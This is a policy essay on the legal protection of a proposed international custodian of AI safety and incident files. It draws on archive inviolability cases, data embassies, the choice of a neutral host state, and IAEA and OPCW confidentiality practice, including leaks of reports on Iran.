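Slovenia uses the euro, so its central bank belongs to the system led by the European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt, and its governor sits on the ECB's Governing Council. Some of the files therefore concerned ECB business. Slovenia's central bank objected on these grounds, but the authorities continued without involving the ECB, which spent the next two years trying to protect its documents.

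| Date | What the ECB did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2016 | Its president protested in writing | The authorities replied that they would consider objections once they had the documents |
| 26 July 2016 | Proposed a way to pick out its documents before investigators used them | The Prosecutor-General called this interference |
| 5 August 2016 | Challenged the search orders in a Slovenian court | The court dismissed the case in four days, and the Supreme Court rejected the appeal in October |
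| 16 November 2016 | Asked the Ljubljana court to stop investigators from copying the electronic files | The court refused the next day, and the copying went ahead with an ECB observer in the room |
| 17 January 2017 | Complained to the Constitutional Court | The court dismissed the complaint in April 2018 |
| 13 February 2018 | Sent criteria for identifying its documents | By 13 June the police had finished examining everything |

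The Slovenian prosecutors did take some care. For a time they told the police not to open the files, and they limited access to a small number of people. The ECB also took about eight months to send its criteria and never convincingly explained the delay.

The European Commission, which enforces EU law, sued Slovenia in April 2019. In June 2020 the Slovenian prime minister asked on what conditions the Commission would drop the case, according to The Slovenia Times' *EU court rules Slovenia breached inviolability of ECB archives*. It did not, and on 17 December the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020) that Slovenia had broken the protocol by taking the files without the ECB's consent. The court also found that Slovenia had then failed in its duty to cooperate, because it neither let the ECB identify its own documents nor returned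 the ones the police didn't need.

The judges interpreted the protection generously. The ECB did not have to label its documents beforehand or show that the seizure had harmed it. The EU's archives include every document, in any medium, that its institutions or their staff write or receive in the course of their work, even if it is kept outside EU premises. The legal scholar Marek Zieliński considers this definition very broad because it covers documents that national central banks keep.

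But the police could still seek access to the files despite their inviolability. Investigators can ask the institution to waive its protection and, if it refuses, ask the EU's courts to force it to give access. A similar rule for AI custodians would solve a problem that the judges in *Simić* left open. If a custodian held the log that proved an engineer innocent, a court attached to the treaty would decide whether to release it, rather than the local police or the custodian's director. That seems better than absolute confidentiality, provided that states can agree on who appoints the judges.

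The ruling is much less encouraging about protection in practice. The judges declared that Slovenia had broken the law and ordered it to pay the Commission's costs. Fines would have required a second case. The Slovenian authorities still had the documents when the judges heard the case in June 2020. The ECB had treaty protection, a powerful ally willing to sue and a court that Slovenia had to obey. A new AI custodian would be lucky to have one of these, so its treaty should provide a court that can act within hours to stop the police from opening files.

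Police will sometimes have a good reason to search without warning. For example, an employee of the custodian might sell an unpatched flaw to criminals with a director's knowledge. The judges accepted that having to ask first could harm some investigations, but thought a surprise search was unnecessary in Ljubljana because the authorities had already requested documents several times. A headquarters agreement could let police seal a computer immediately and leave a jointly chosen judge to decide what they may read. If the custodian also encrypted its files and kept the keys in another country, a host state that ignored this procedure would gain little.

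### How a document loses its protection

The ECB's papers stayed protected in Ljubljana because the judges found that the ECB and the national central banks, as parts of the same system, were too closely linked for the national banks to count as outsiders. Slovenia had argued that an organisation's document leaves its archive once somebody else has it, and the judges did not reject this in general.

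This distinction matters whenever an AI custodian shares information. An AI security institute that formed part of the custodian's structure, as the Slovenian bank did of the ECB's, could claim the same protection for its copies. A ministry in Barbados that received a warning would have a much weaker claim. British judges have dealt in more detail with copies held by outsiders.

The International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organisation based in London, tried to keep the price of tin stable until it ran out of money in 1985. In the lawsuits that followed, it tried to exclude from evidence internal documents that had reached other parties. A 1972 order gave its archives the same inviolability as an embassy's. The opposing lawyers argued that the order protected the archives only from the British state, so even a thief could use a stolen document in court.

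Lord Bridge, who gave the leading judgment in the House of Lords, rejected the argument. He thought a court that accepted a stolen document would help defeat the purpose of the protection. The council won on this point but lost the dispute over the documents. The case note *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd* records the Lords' finding that people with the council's authority had supplied them. A recipient who could reasonably assume that an official had authority was also entitled to use what the official gave him. In Britain, a custodian might lose protection for a file if its press officer sent it to a company's lawyers by mistake.

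The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018) concerned a leaked cable from the US embassy in London. Britain had removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean between 1971 and 1973, and in 2010 it created a marine reserve around the islands. Olivier Bancoult, who chaired a refugees' group, claimed that officials wanted the reserve in order to stop the islanders from returning. His main evidence was the cable, which WikiLeaks had passed to newspapers. It reported a British official as saying that a marine park would in effect end the islanders' resettlement claims.

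The British government objected that the cable belonged to the embassy's inviolable archive, using another state's protection to defend itself against its former subjects. A host state could likewise invoke a custodian's protection to block the use of an incident file that embarrassed one of its ministries, so the custodian should be able to waive protection without the host's consent.

All seven judges held that the lower court should have admitted the cable, although five thought it couldn't have changed the result. They gave two reasons for admitting it. The embassy had sent the cable to Washington and elsewhere, and the leaked copy had probably come from one of those places, so it was no longer part of the London archive. The newspapers had also made its contents public, and Lord Sumption wrote that once this happens, there is nothing left to protect.

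Under Lord Sumption's test for the first point, a document remains in an embassy's archive if the embassy's staff control it directly or have passed it to another part of their government on terms that keep it under their control. Lady Hale thought that a confidentiality marking could be such a term. The cable was marked "Confidential", but Lord Mance saw no sign that the embassy had limited what Washington could do with it. A custodian that warned Barbados should therefore attach explicit conditions to the document, and the treaty should state that every copy remains part of the custodian's archive.

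A treaty would be less help against a leak. British courts would probably admit a custodian's file once anyone could read it online, despite the ICRC's arguments about its own leaked reports. Lord Sumption left open whether the person who leaked a document could rely on the publicity he had created. Lord Mance left room for an exception to a document's protection where state security is at stake. In 1946 a Canadian court convicted a man named Rose partly on papers that a defector had stolen from the Soviet embassy. The exception is controversial, but a host might well want to invoke it if it found a description of an AI-assisted attack on its power grid. A custodian's treaty should expressly exclude the exception.

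### Servers under another country's law

Most AI safety information is digital, and some governments already have arrangements for keeping their data abroad. After large cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia realised how much it depended on its computer systems, and in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg for the first data embassy. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) lists Estonia's land, population and business registers and its official gazette among the contents of the servers, which are in a data centre in Betzdorf. Luxembourg must stay out, and Estonia decides who may read or change the data. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

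Bahrain chose a different method in 2018, passing a law that allows a foreign country's law to apply to data in approved cloud centres on Bahraini territory. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, gives Swiss law as an example. Saudi Arabia opened a consultation on a broader draft, the Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025, and the World Economic Forum still described it as a draft in May 2026.

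| Arrangement | Legal basis | What runs there | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia and Monaco in Luxembourg | Treaty between two governments | The guest state's own data | The guest state's |
| Bahrain | Bahraini statute, with approval for each cloud provider | Foreign customers' data | The foreign state's |
| Saudi draft, private hub | Statute, with further agreements or approvals | A dedicated facility for one guest country | Only the guest state's |
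| Saudi draft, extended hub | The same | Work of an operator or its users | The guest state's |
| Saudi draft, virtual hub | The same | Foreign customers' work on shared equipment | That of a foreign state that the customer designates |

A host can pass a law like Bahrain's quickly, without negotiating a treaty with every customer's government, but it could also repeal the law without asking them. The World Economic Forum considers treaties stronger on inviolability and warns that weak or incomplete laws leave loopholes. The host's location matters too, because a law could not have kept servers running through the 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf.

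Under all these arrangements, some state can still demand the data. A developer that put its incident files in a Saudi hub and designated American law would gain no protection from an American subpoena. A Geneva foundation that stored its files in Bahrain under Swiss law would still be subject to Swiss courts.

The paper also proposes practical rules that would suit an AI custodian's agreement with its host. The parties would log every request for access, by the host or anyone else, and an independent body, such as a joint commission, would regularly review the logs. The guest could encrypt its data without giving a key to any intermediary, and could move all of it out if relations with the host worsened. The right to leave may be the most valuable of these rules, since the guest could use it without going to court.

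At Davos in January 2026, Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss state secretary for foreign affairs, offered Switzerland as a host for other governments' data, citing its neutrality, stability and technical expertise. He compared the planned rules to a Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects embassies, because they would spare countries from starting from scratch each time, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). The paper that followed in May is only guidance for negotiators and gives nobody immunity.

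### Why a government gets this more easily

Luxembourg could agree to apply Estonian law because Estonia has laws, courts and police. A private foundation has only its own statutes, which some country's courts interpret. If Luxembourg searched Estonia's servers, Estonia could complain to a fellow member of the EU and NATO, move its data and perhaps discourage other customers. A foundation could do little more than take legal action and publicize the search.

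Whether a host protects an archive also depends on what the archive contains. Few foreign prosecutors want to seize Estonia's land register, and Estonia keeps copies at home. An archive of AI incident files would contain evidence that prosecutors, injured companies and spies all want, and a host that protected it would have to justify doing so to each of them. The World Economic Forum describes the newer arrangements as a way to store and process non-sensitive data abroad, but a custodian would be asking a host to protect files that many governments might prefer to keep at home. At Davos, the head of the Swiss statistics office asked whether the planned framework would distinguish between kinds of data, and Cathy Li of the World Economic Forum called this the first question that governments must answer.

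A private body can still get protection if a host state is keen enough to give it. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, is legally a Swiss foundation, and Switzerland gave it privileges and immunities in 2009. The ICRC opened a delegation in Luxembourg in 2022 to work on protecting its data. But governments sit on Gavi's board and pay for much of its work, and the ICRC's mandate comes from the Geneva Conventions. An AI foundation would have a better chance if several governments joined its board before it applied, though it would then answer to some states, which the idea in its purest form tries to avoid.

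The World Economic Forum's definition of a digital embassy mentions organisations as well as countries. An international body that states created by treaty would fit it well, because the host could promise to treat the body's servers like those of a foreign government. The 1972 British order for the Tin Council gave similar protection to paper records.

### What neutrality has been worth

Supporters of a neutral custodian usually want the host to do more than stay out of wars. They hope it will resist foreign demands for data and that rivals will trust it. The experience of the banking network SWIFT partly supports the first hope.

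SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on its American data centre, which held copies of European messages. Newspapers revealed this in 2006. SWIFT then built a centre in Switzerland and stopped copying messages sent within Europe to the United States. American subpoenas could no longer reach much of the data, so the US government had to negotiate with the EU. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement in February 2010. Under a second one, which took effect that August, the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each request before SWIFT sends data from Europe.

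The Americans still got data, but on terms that Europeans had helped to write. This is encouraging for a custodian, because moving the only copy out of the United States meant that the Americans had to negotiate for data they could previously order SWIFT to hand over. SWIFT may be a special case, though, because it was essential to the world's banks and had the EU's support. The new centre's location outside the United States seems to have mattered more than Swiss neutrality.

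Switzerland's record with Crypto AG is much worse. The Swiss company sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments, many of which presumably found its nationality reassuring. In February 2020, journalists in the United States, Germany and Switzerland revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened the machines so that they could read customers' messages. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the foreign owners since 1993 and had eventually benefited from the arrangement.

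The Crypto AG case shows that officials in a neutral country can cooperate with foreign spies and say nothing for decades. It doesn't show that Switzerland would spy on an international body, since Crypto AG was a commercial supplier without any treaty protection. A custodian's staff should still choose their own encryption, let outside experts inspect it, and avoid depending on equipment from any one country, including the host.

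Swiss authorities also help foreign police openly. Swiss law forbids foreign officials to gather evidence in the country without permission, but an American prosecutor can ask Swiss officials to search and seize for him if the conduct would also be a crime in Switzerland. In 2021 the Geneva email company Proton had to record the internet address of a French climate activist after French police asked for Swiss help, though it could not hand over the contents of his encrypted messages. Alabama's inquiry into OpenAI rests on a consumer protection statute, so the state probably could not use this route unless prosecutors opened a criminal case. Immunity under a headquarters agreement would stop the Swiss authorities from collecting a custodian's files for anyone.

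Rivals' trust is harder for a host state to keep than legal independence. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. That August, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow because it no longer considered Switzerland neutral. The refusal stopped Switzerland from providing a service it traditionally offers countries that have broken off relations. American and Chinese officials still met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI, and again in 2025 to discuss tariffs. For a custodian of AI safety information, American and Chinese trust matters more than Russia's, but holding talks in a country is less risky than depositing files there.

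In April 2024, Swiss campaigners submitted a popular initiative to add stricter neutrality to the constitution, including a ban on most sanctions that the UN has not ordered. The Swiss government recommended rejecting it. The text covered alliances and sanctions but did not mention archives or requests from foreign police, so it would affect a custodian mainly through its reputation in Moscow and Beijing.

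Singapore has been courting both American and Chinese AI companies. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Google DeepMind opened laboratories there while Chinese companies such as Tencent expanded. Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion that December. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the two companies to undo the sale, claiming jurisdiction on the grounds that Manus still had a presence in China.

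The following June, the US government barred people who aren't American from using Anthropic's Mythos model. METR considers it important, in the worst cases, for investigators to run the model involved in an incident, and such a ban would stop a custodian's Singaporean investigators from doing so. Both governments acted on a company within their reach, not on Singapore itself, and the company's Singaporean address or customers made no difference. A custodian would have the same problem with any developer that wanted to send it files, wherever the custodian had its seat.

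### Four possible seats

| Seat | Neutrality | Experience as a host | Main weakness for a custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Permanent, and recognised by the European powers in 1815 | The ICRC, many UN bodies, and private foundations with immunity | Russia no longer accepts its neutrality, and a private body without immunity is open to legal assistance requests |
| Austria | Permanent under a constitutional law of 1955 | The IAEA and other UN bodies in Vienna | EU membership exposes local cloud companies to orders from other member states |
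| Luxembourg | None; a founding member of NATO | The data embassies of Estonia and Monaco | The same EU orders, and an alliance with the United States |
| Singapore | A policy of balance between the powers, without a special legal status | The secretariat of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, and an Interpol centre | Both powers can put pressure on the companies that operate there |

Since August 2026, EU rules have let judicial authorities in one member state directly order a cloud company in another to produce data. A custodian in Vienna or Luxembourg could avoid this by running its own servers or keeping the only keys. The EU's Court of Justice protected the ECB under the protocol, which covers the EU's own bodies, including the AI Office in Brussels. A separate international organisation would not automatically get that protection and would have to rely on its agreement with the host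 state.

Switzerland looks like the best host for a private body, mainly because it has already granted immunity to foundations and has accepted the ICRC's secrecy for more than a century. Its neutrality also helps, though probably less than its experience as a host. Austria is almost as good for a treaty body, especially one that sends out inspectors and could learn from the IAEA's staff. China might accept Singapore more readily than any European city, but Singapore would have to show that it could protect an archive that both the US and Chinese governments wanted to see. The Manus affair did not test that.

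Luxembourg would be an odd choice for a custodian whose main appeal was neutrality, since China would see it as a NATO member. For backup servers it may be the best of the four, because it has already negotiated two agreements of the right kind. A custodian could keep its staff in Geneva, an encrypted copy of the archive in Luxembourg, and part of each key in a third country. If Swiss police then broke the agreement, they couldn't read the files they found. Sanctions from outside could still shut down the custodian's bank accounts and software, as the ICC has had reason to fear in The Hague. The custodian would also need a separate agreement with each host, and each government would probably ask what it was protecting before signing.

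## Do inspection agencies keep states' secrets? The nuclear precedent

If a host state keeps its word, a custodian's files are safe from the local police, but the custodian's staff and the governments it reports to can still leak them. The IAEA has the longest record on this because it has held confidential information about other countries' nuclear plants at its Vienna headquarters for more than sixty years. It seems to have kept industrial secrets well. But its confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists the day governments receive them, and Iran accuses it of passing information to Israel.

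### What the agency promises

The IAEA uses the term "safeguards" for its inspections and its accounting of nuclear material. Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* that joining the agency does not oblige a state to accept safeguards. The state must consent to them, usually by signing a safeguards agreement. Once it consents, the agency's founding Statute allows inspectors to examine designs and operating records, and gives them access at all times to the places, data and people they need.

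In return, the agency promises confidentiality. Article VII of the Statute forbids the director general and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn in their work. INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model for safeguards agreements (reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026), is more detailed. Its paragraph 5 requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect what it learns and forbids it to pass this information to any state, organisation or person.

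Paragraph 5 has two exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its 35-state Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as safeguards require. It may also publish summaries of the nuclear material it monitors if the Board and the states directly concerned agree.

The model agreement also limits what the agency collects. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can insist that inspectors read especially sensitive design information on the state's premises. The agency then receives no copy, as long as its inspectors can return to reread the information. Under a rule of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, a company in the United States can ask for this treatment, but it must identify the document and give its reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate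 with the IAEA.

States also have a say over who reads their secrets, since an inspector can work in a country only with its consent. A state can easily turn down one person, but if it keeps refusing inspectors, the director general can take the matter to the Board. If an AI agency had the same rule, the United States and China could each refuse every inspector from the other.

### What states asked for in 1996

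After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from the IAEA. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement that gives the agency far more information. States that sign it must describe every building on a nuclear site, their research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and workshops that make equipment such as tubes for enrichment centrifuges. Because they would be disclosing so much more, governments wanted stronger guarantees of secrecy.

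*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the debate over confidentiality draft by draft. At the first meetings, in July 1996, Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality. Spain wanted the protocol to spell out the IAEA's responsibility if information leaked. Germany proposed that every member state treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws. South Korea suggested an independent commission of a few states to oversee the confidentiality rules.

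None of these three proposals survived. Article 15 of the protocol requires a "stringent regime" that includes general principles, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for breaches. The Board approves and reviews the regime. The agency's officials had argued that the treaty should not fix the practical measures because they would need constant updating. That was reasonable, but it left states with no outside body to complain to if their secrets leaked.

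Article 7 is more useful as a model for AI. A state may restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, keep a site safe, or prevent the spread of information that would help someone build a bomb. Germany also wanted to protect anything "classified". The Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it liked, and the negotiators left the word out. Under the final text, as Rosenthal and his colleagues read it, the state decides which facts are commercially sensitive, but the agency decides what it has to do to check the site. An AI developer would be tempted to call an embarrassing log a trade secret, and a rule like this would let it protect its technical methods without concealing an accident.

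Negotiators also protected secrets by requiring states to report less. An early draft of the protocol would have required states to report how many centrifuge tubes and similar items each factory made and could make. Brazil called such figures sensitive, and Belgium said that companies would be reluctant to release their actual output. The final version requires only a description of the scale of operations.

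### From an enrichment plant to a newspaper

Inspectors measure the material in a plant and check the operator's records, and analysts in Vienna compare the results with everything else they know about the country. The agency releases very little of this information about most states. In its report for 2007, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 47 of the 82 states that had both kinds of agreement in force. It had not finished looking for undeclared activities in the other 35. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, these annual reports give no results for individual countries.

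When a country is under suspicion, the director general writes separate reports on it, with figures for its stocks and descriptions of its plants, and sends them to the Board. Each government then has its own copies, held by diplomats who have made no promise to the agency. In December 2020 Reuters obtained a confidential report on Iran's plans to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges at Natanz. Iran's ambassador to the agency complained, according to *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

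Two months later the ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, set out Iran's full complaint in a letter that the IAEA circulated at Iran's request as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). He blamed GovAtom, the website on which member states read the reports. He said more than 1,000 people from every member state, not only those on the Board, could log in, including some who had left their diplomatic posts. He also objected that the agency marked the reports "restricted distribution" instead of "confidential". He complained about former officials too, naming a past head of the safeguards department, although staff promise to stay silent after they leave.

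These are Iran's allegations, and the number of users is its own figure. But the reports clearly do leak, since news agencies quote them. Identifying who leaks them is much harder. Any of about 180 governments could do so, often with a motive to embarrass Iran, and the agency can't discipline a government's diplomats.

Iran also argued that the reports contain too much detail. Its agreement with the agency allows published summaries of its nuclear material in "effective kilograms", whereas the reports give amounts down to the gram. For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Iran's stock before the 2025 war, about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, comes to 440 × 0.6², or about 158 effective kilograms. About 63 tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent would give the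 same total. Iran's stock is close to bomb material and the reactor fuel is not, so a summary in this unit would hide what other governments most need to know unless it also gave the enrichment level.

For this reason the complaint about detail seems to me weaker than the complaint about leaks. The Statute provides for the agency to report violations to its members and the UN Security Council, and Iran accepted regular reports to both the Board and the Council under the 2015 nuclear deal. But Iran can fairly say that it never agreed to publication in a newspaper. An AI agency that had to warn governments about a dangerous model would face the same difficulty, because it would have to give them enough information to act on and couldn't control what they did with it.

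### The listening devices in Iraq

The clearest abuse of an inspectorate involved the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM. The Security Council created it in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and much of its equipment. Iraq hid documents and moved material ahead of inspections, so from 1996 the inspectors used radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units doing the hiding. American experts helped process the recordings and had largely taken over the work by 1998.

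In January 1999 American newspapers reported that Washington had used the operation to learn about Saddam Hussein's security apparatus. That March the *Washington Post* reported a more serious abuse. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi factories sent pictures to Baghdad by radio, and American technicians had hidden equipment in the relay system and used it to pick up Iraqi military communications. According to the newspaper, UNSCOM did not know. The US State Department said its cooperation was meant to help the inspectors overcome Iraqi concealment. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone.

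The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998. The military analyst William Arkin argued soon afterwards that the targets, which included the headquarters and barracks of Saddam's security services, drew on what UNSCOM's inspectors had learned. The target list doesn't prove this, because intelligence agencies have other ways to find such sites. Still, it is well established that the United States, a member of the Security Council, used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for itself. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in after the bombing.

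Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of espionage for years. The accusation was partly true, although many people had dismissed it and Iraq did use it as an excuse for obstruction.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees instead of people on loan from their governments. Its head, Hans Blix, who had earlier run the IAEA, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return. An AI inspectorate would find these rules hard to follow, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for a few companies and government institutes, which also have most of the software for testing them. If UK AISI lent the inspectorate its testing tools, a Chinese developer would want to know what else the tools recorded.

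### Iran and the IAEA

Iran first complained formally about leaks in September 2005. It asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attack on Iran's nuclear sites when writing reports. The attack came in June 2025, and the dispute over confidentiality became much more bitter in the weeks around it.

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported to its Board that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. The director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had clearly established this and that it went back some years. Iran, the country that complains most about leaks, denied it. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2022 that Iranian officials obtained such documents in the early 2000s and used them to prepare answers to inspectors' questions. If the agency is right, this is its best-documented loss of secrets.

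On 12 June the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow on 22 June. Iranian media published papers that they claimed showed the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated. Iranian officials also accused Grossi of preparing the ground for the war. He answered that his report contained nothing new and could hardly justify military action. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran also withdrew the accreditation of two inspectors over papers taken from Fordow.

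| Claim | What is established | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports on Iran reach the press | News agencies quote them, often on the day they go out | Who passes them on |
| Iran obtained the agency's own documents | The agency reported this to its Board in May 2025 | Iran denies it |
| The agency gave Israel information | Israel attacked sites that the agency had inspected | Whether any information came from the agency; no public evidence confirms it |
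| Inspectors removed papers from Fordow | Iran withdrew two inspectors' accreditation over this | Whether they meant to, and whether anyone outside the agency saw the papers |

The attacks themselves are poor evidence that the agency helped Israel. An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz plant in 2002, and the American, British and French governments revealed Fordow in 2009. Israeli agents stole Iran's archive on its nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018. Israel didn't need an informer in Vienna to know where the plants were, although details of their layout or staff would still have been valuable.

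The Fordow papers are a smaller matter, but they concern the rule that is supposed to protect states. Even if the inspectors made an innocent mistake, they could still take away documents that a state wanted to keep on its premises.

By November 2026 the agency had lost the ability to monitor most of Iran's nuclear programme. In September its Board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that inspectors had not visited the sites bombed in 2025 and had since inspected only one plant, the Bushehr power station. Israel and the United States had begun attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening further strikes.

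A plant at Isfahan shows how badly trust has broken down. Iran told the IAEA about it in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran could be withholding the location because it expects an air strike or because it is hiding uranium, and inspectors can't tell which from Vienna.

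Iran was also worried because the US military had just offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. Iran asked the agency to make sure that nobody disclosed or exploited the information the agency held. The agency replied in writing that it would protect all confidential information, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The exchange became public because the agency described it in a confidential report, which the Associated Press and other news organisations saw on the day it went to member states.

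### Why most states keep reporting

Other countries have not followed Iran. At the end of 2025 the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states, compared with the 82 that had it alongside a full safeguards agreement in 2007. Twelve more had signed it but not brought it into force, including Iran, which signed in 2003 and applied it voluntarily for a time. Germany, which worried more than almost any other country in 1996 about losing its centrifuge technology, brought its protocol into force in April 2004, as did the Netherlands, which has its own enrichment plant.

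These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Many of the 144, such as the Holy See, have little to hide, and some governments accept inspections because suppliers of nuclear fuel and equipment expect it. Brazil, which tried repeatedly to narrow the protocol, has not signed. But if inspectors had been stealing designs, the countries with valuable nuclear industries would have had good reason to resist further disclosure, and most of them accepted it.

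Some direct evidence also exists on industrial secrets. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the agency had broken its duty under paragraph 5, and Spain had told the negotiators in 1996 that confidentiality had never been a problem there. But the three authors worked for an American government laboratory, and the US government is among the least likely to complain about a leak to the United States. Their review also couldn't include thefts that nobody noticed. Iran's 2021 letter claims commercial and industrial damage, but its specific complaints concern quantities of material, descriptions of plants and news reports, not a competitor using a stolen design.

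The most damaging known theft of centrifuge technology was by an employee, not an inspector. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment project, copied the project's centrifuge designs and took them home. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Employees are probably a greater danger than inspectors at AI laboratories too, because hundreds of staff see far more than a visiting team would.

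Some states also physically hide sensitive equipment from inspectors. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant and refused to remove them, citing industrial secrets. After months of argument, the agency accepted a partial view that let inspectors track uranium entering and leaving the machines. AI inspectors could similarly protect a developer's safeguard designs by testing whether a filter stops dangerous requests without reading its code.

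The IAEA has thus best kept the secrets that its reports don't need to mention. It can account for uranium without describing how a centrifuge bearing works, so the drawing never reaches the Board. It has kept locations and quantities less well, because it has to report them when it suspects a country. For AI, the equivalent of the drawing might be a model's training method, which an incident report can often leave out. The equivalent of the uranium stock would be the incident itself or what a model can do, which would go to the governing board and probably leak.

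### The chemical weapons treaty

Japan was right in 1996 that the chemical weapons treaty is more explicit. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), works under the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. Most of its inspections deal with private chemical companies, whose formulas are very valuable. This makes the companies a closer match for AI laboratories than state-run enrichment plants are.

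| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive papers | The state can keep design information on its premises | Photographs and plans needed only for one site can stay there under lock and key |
| Routine reports by states | Only the agency gets the details, unless a problem arises | All member states receive the yearly declarations |
| Staff | They must keep silent, even after leaving | The same, plus a personal secrecy agreement that runs for five years after they leave |
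| Serious breach by staff | Procedures that the Board approves | The director-general may waive immunity, so that a court can try the offender |
| Dispute with a state over a leak | No special body | A commission that the member states appoint |

Several of the Annex's smaller rules would suit an AI body even better than the commission would. Inspectors may not record things they notice by accident that are unrelated to the treaty. The organisation must, as far as it can, store information in a form that doesn't identify the plant. The inspected state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. A state can also mark its own information as confidential, and the state has final authority over the level of confidentiality, according to the OPCW (2008).

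If immunity could not be waived, an inspector who sold a secret would be safe from prosecution in the country where he sold it. But the threat of prosecution works only if some country has a law against what he did, which is why Germany wanted states to extend their own secrecy laws to IAEA staff.

The Annex is weaker on compensation, because the organisation is not liable for anything its staff leak. If they leaked a company's formula, the culprit could be dismissed or even tried, but the company would have no claim against the OPCW. This would be a serious objection for an AI developer with a model worth billions. But full liability would bankrupt any likely custodian, so its founders might have to buy insurance or ask governments to guarantee a limited sum.

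The Annex also allows wider sharing than the IAEA does. Members routinely receive one another's initial and annual declarations, because each wants to judge for itself whether the others are complying. Each must protect this information according to its classification and, if the OPCW asks, explain how. The rule is better than nothing, but it relies on nearly two hundred governments to police themselves. Twenty years after its founding, the OPCW (2017) was still revising its guidelines on classifying information, releasing it and dealing with breaches. Such rules also don't protect against spies, who tried to hack the organisation's network in 2018.

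In 2021, Iran proposed a commission for the IAEA, citing the OPCW's. The idea is sensible regardless of who proposes it, and it is close to what South Korea had wanted 25 years earlier. A commission could have investigated the complaint about former officials and perhaps settled it, but it could not have stopped the leaks to the press unless governments had let it question their diplomats.

### Does an AI safety file work as a target list?

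Iran's fear rests on the fact that nuclear plants stay where they are. Someone who learned the layout of an underground enrichment hall in 2015 could still use that knowledge in 2025. Much AI safety information goes out of date faster. A vendor can patch a software flaw within days, and a test of what one model can do becomes less informative each time the developer releases another.

Until it is patched, though, a flaw is more dangerous than a map, because an attacker needs only a laptop to use it. If an AI agency described such a flaw in a report to 35 governments, it should expect some to exploit the flaw and one to show the report to a journalist. The IAEA's option of reading on the premises makes most sense here. The agency could tell the Board that a serious flaw exists, who has to fix it and by when, and send the technical description only to the vendor.

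Large data centres are closer to enrichment plants. They cost billions, cannot be moved and are visible in satellite images. An adversary would therefore learn little from an inspectorate's record of their addresses, but a great deal from its records of where the guards stand, how the cooling works and which part of the building holds the most advanced model. A body that checked how well developers protect their models would have to collect such details. The attacks on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 suggest that armed forces already regard these buildings as targets.

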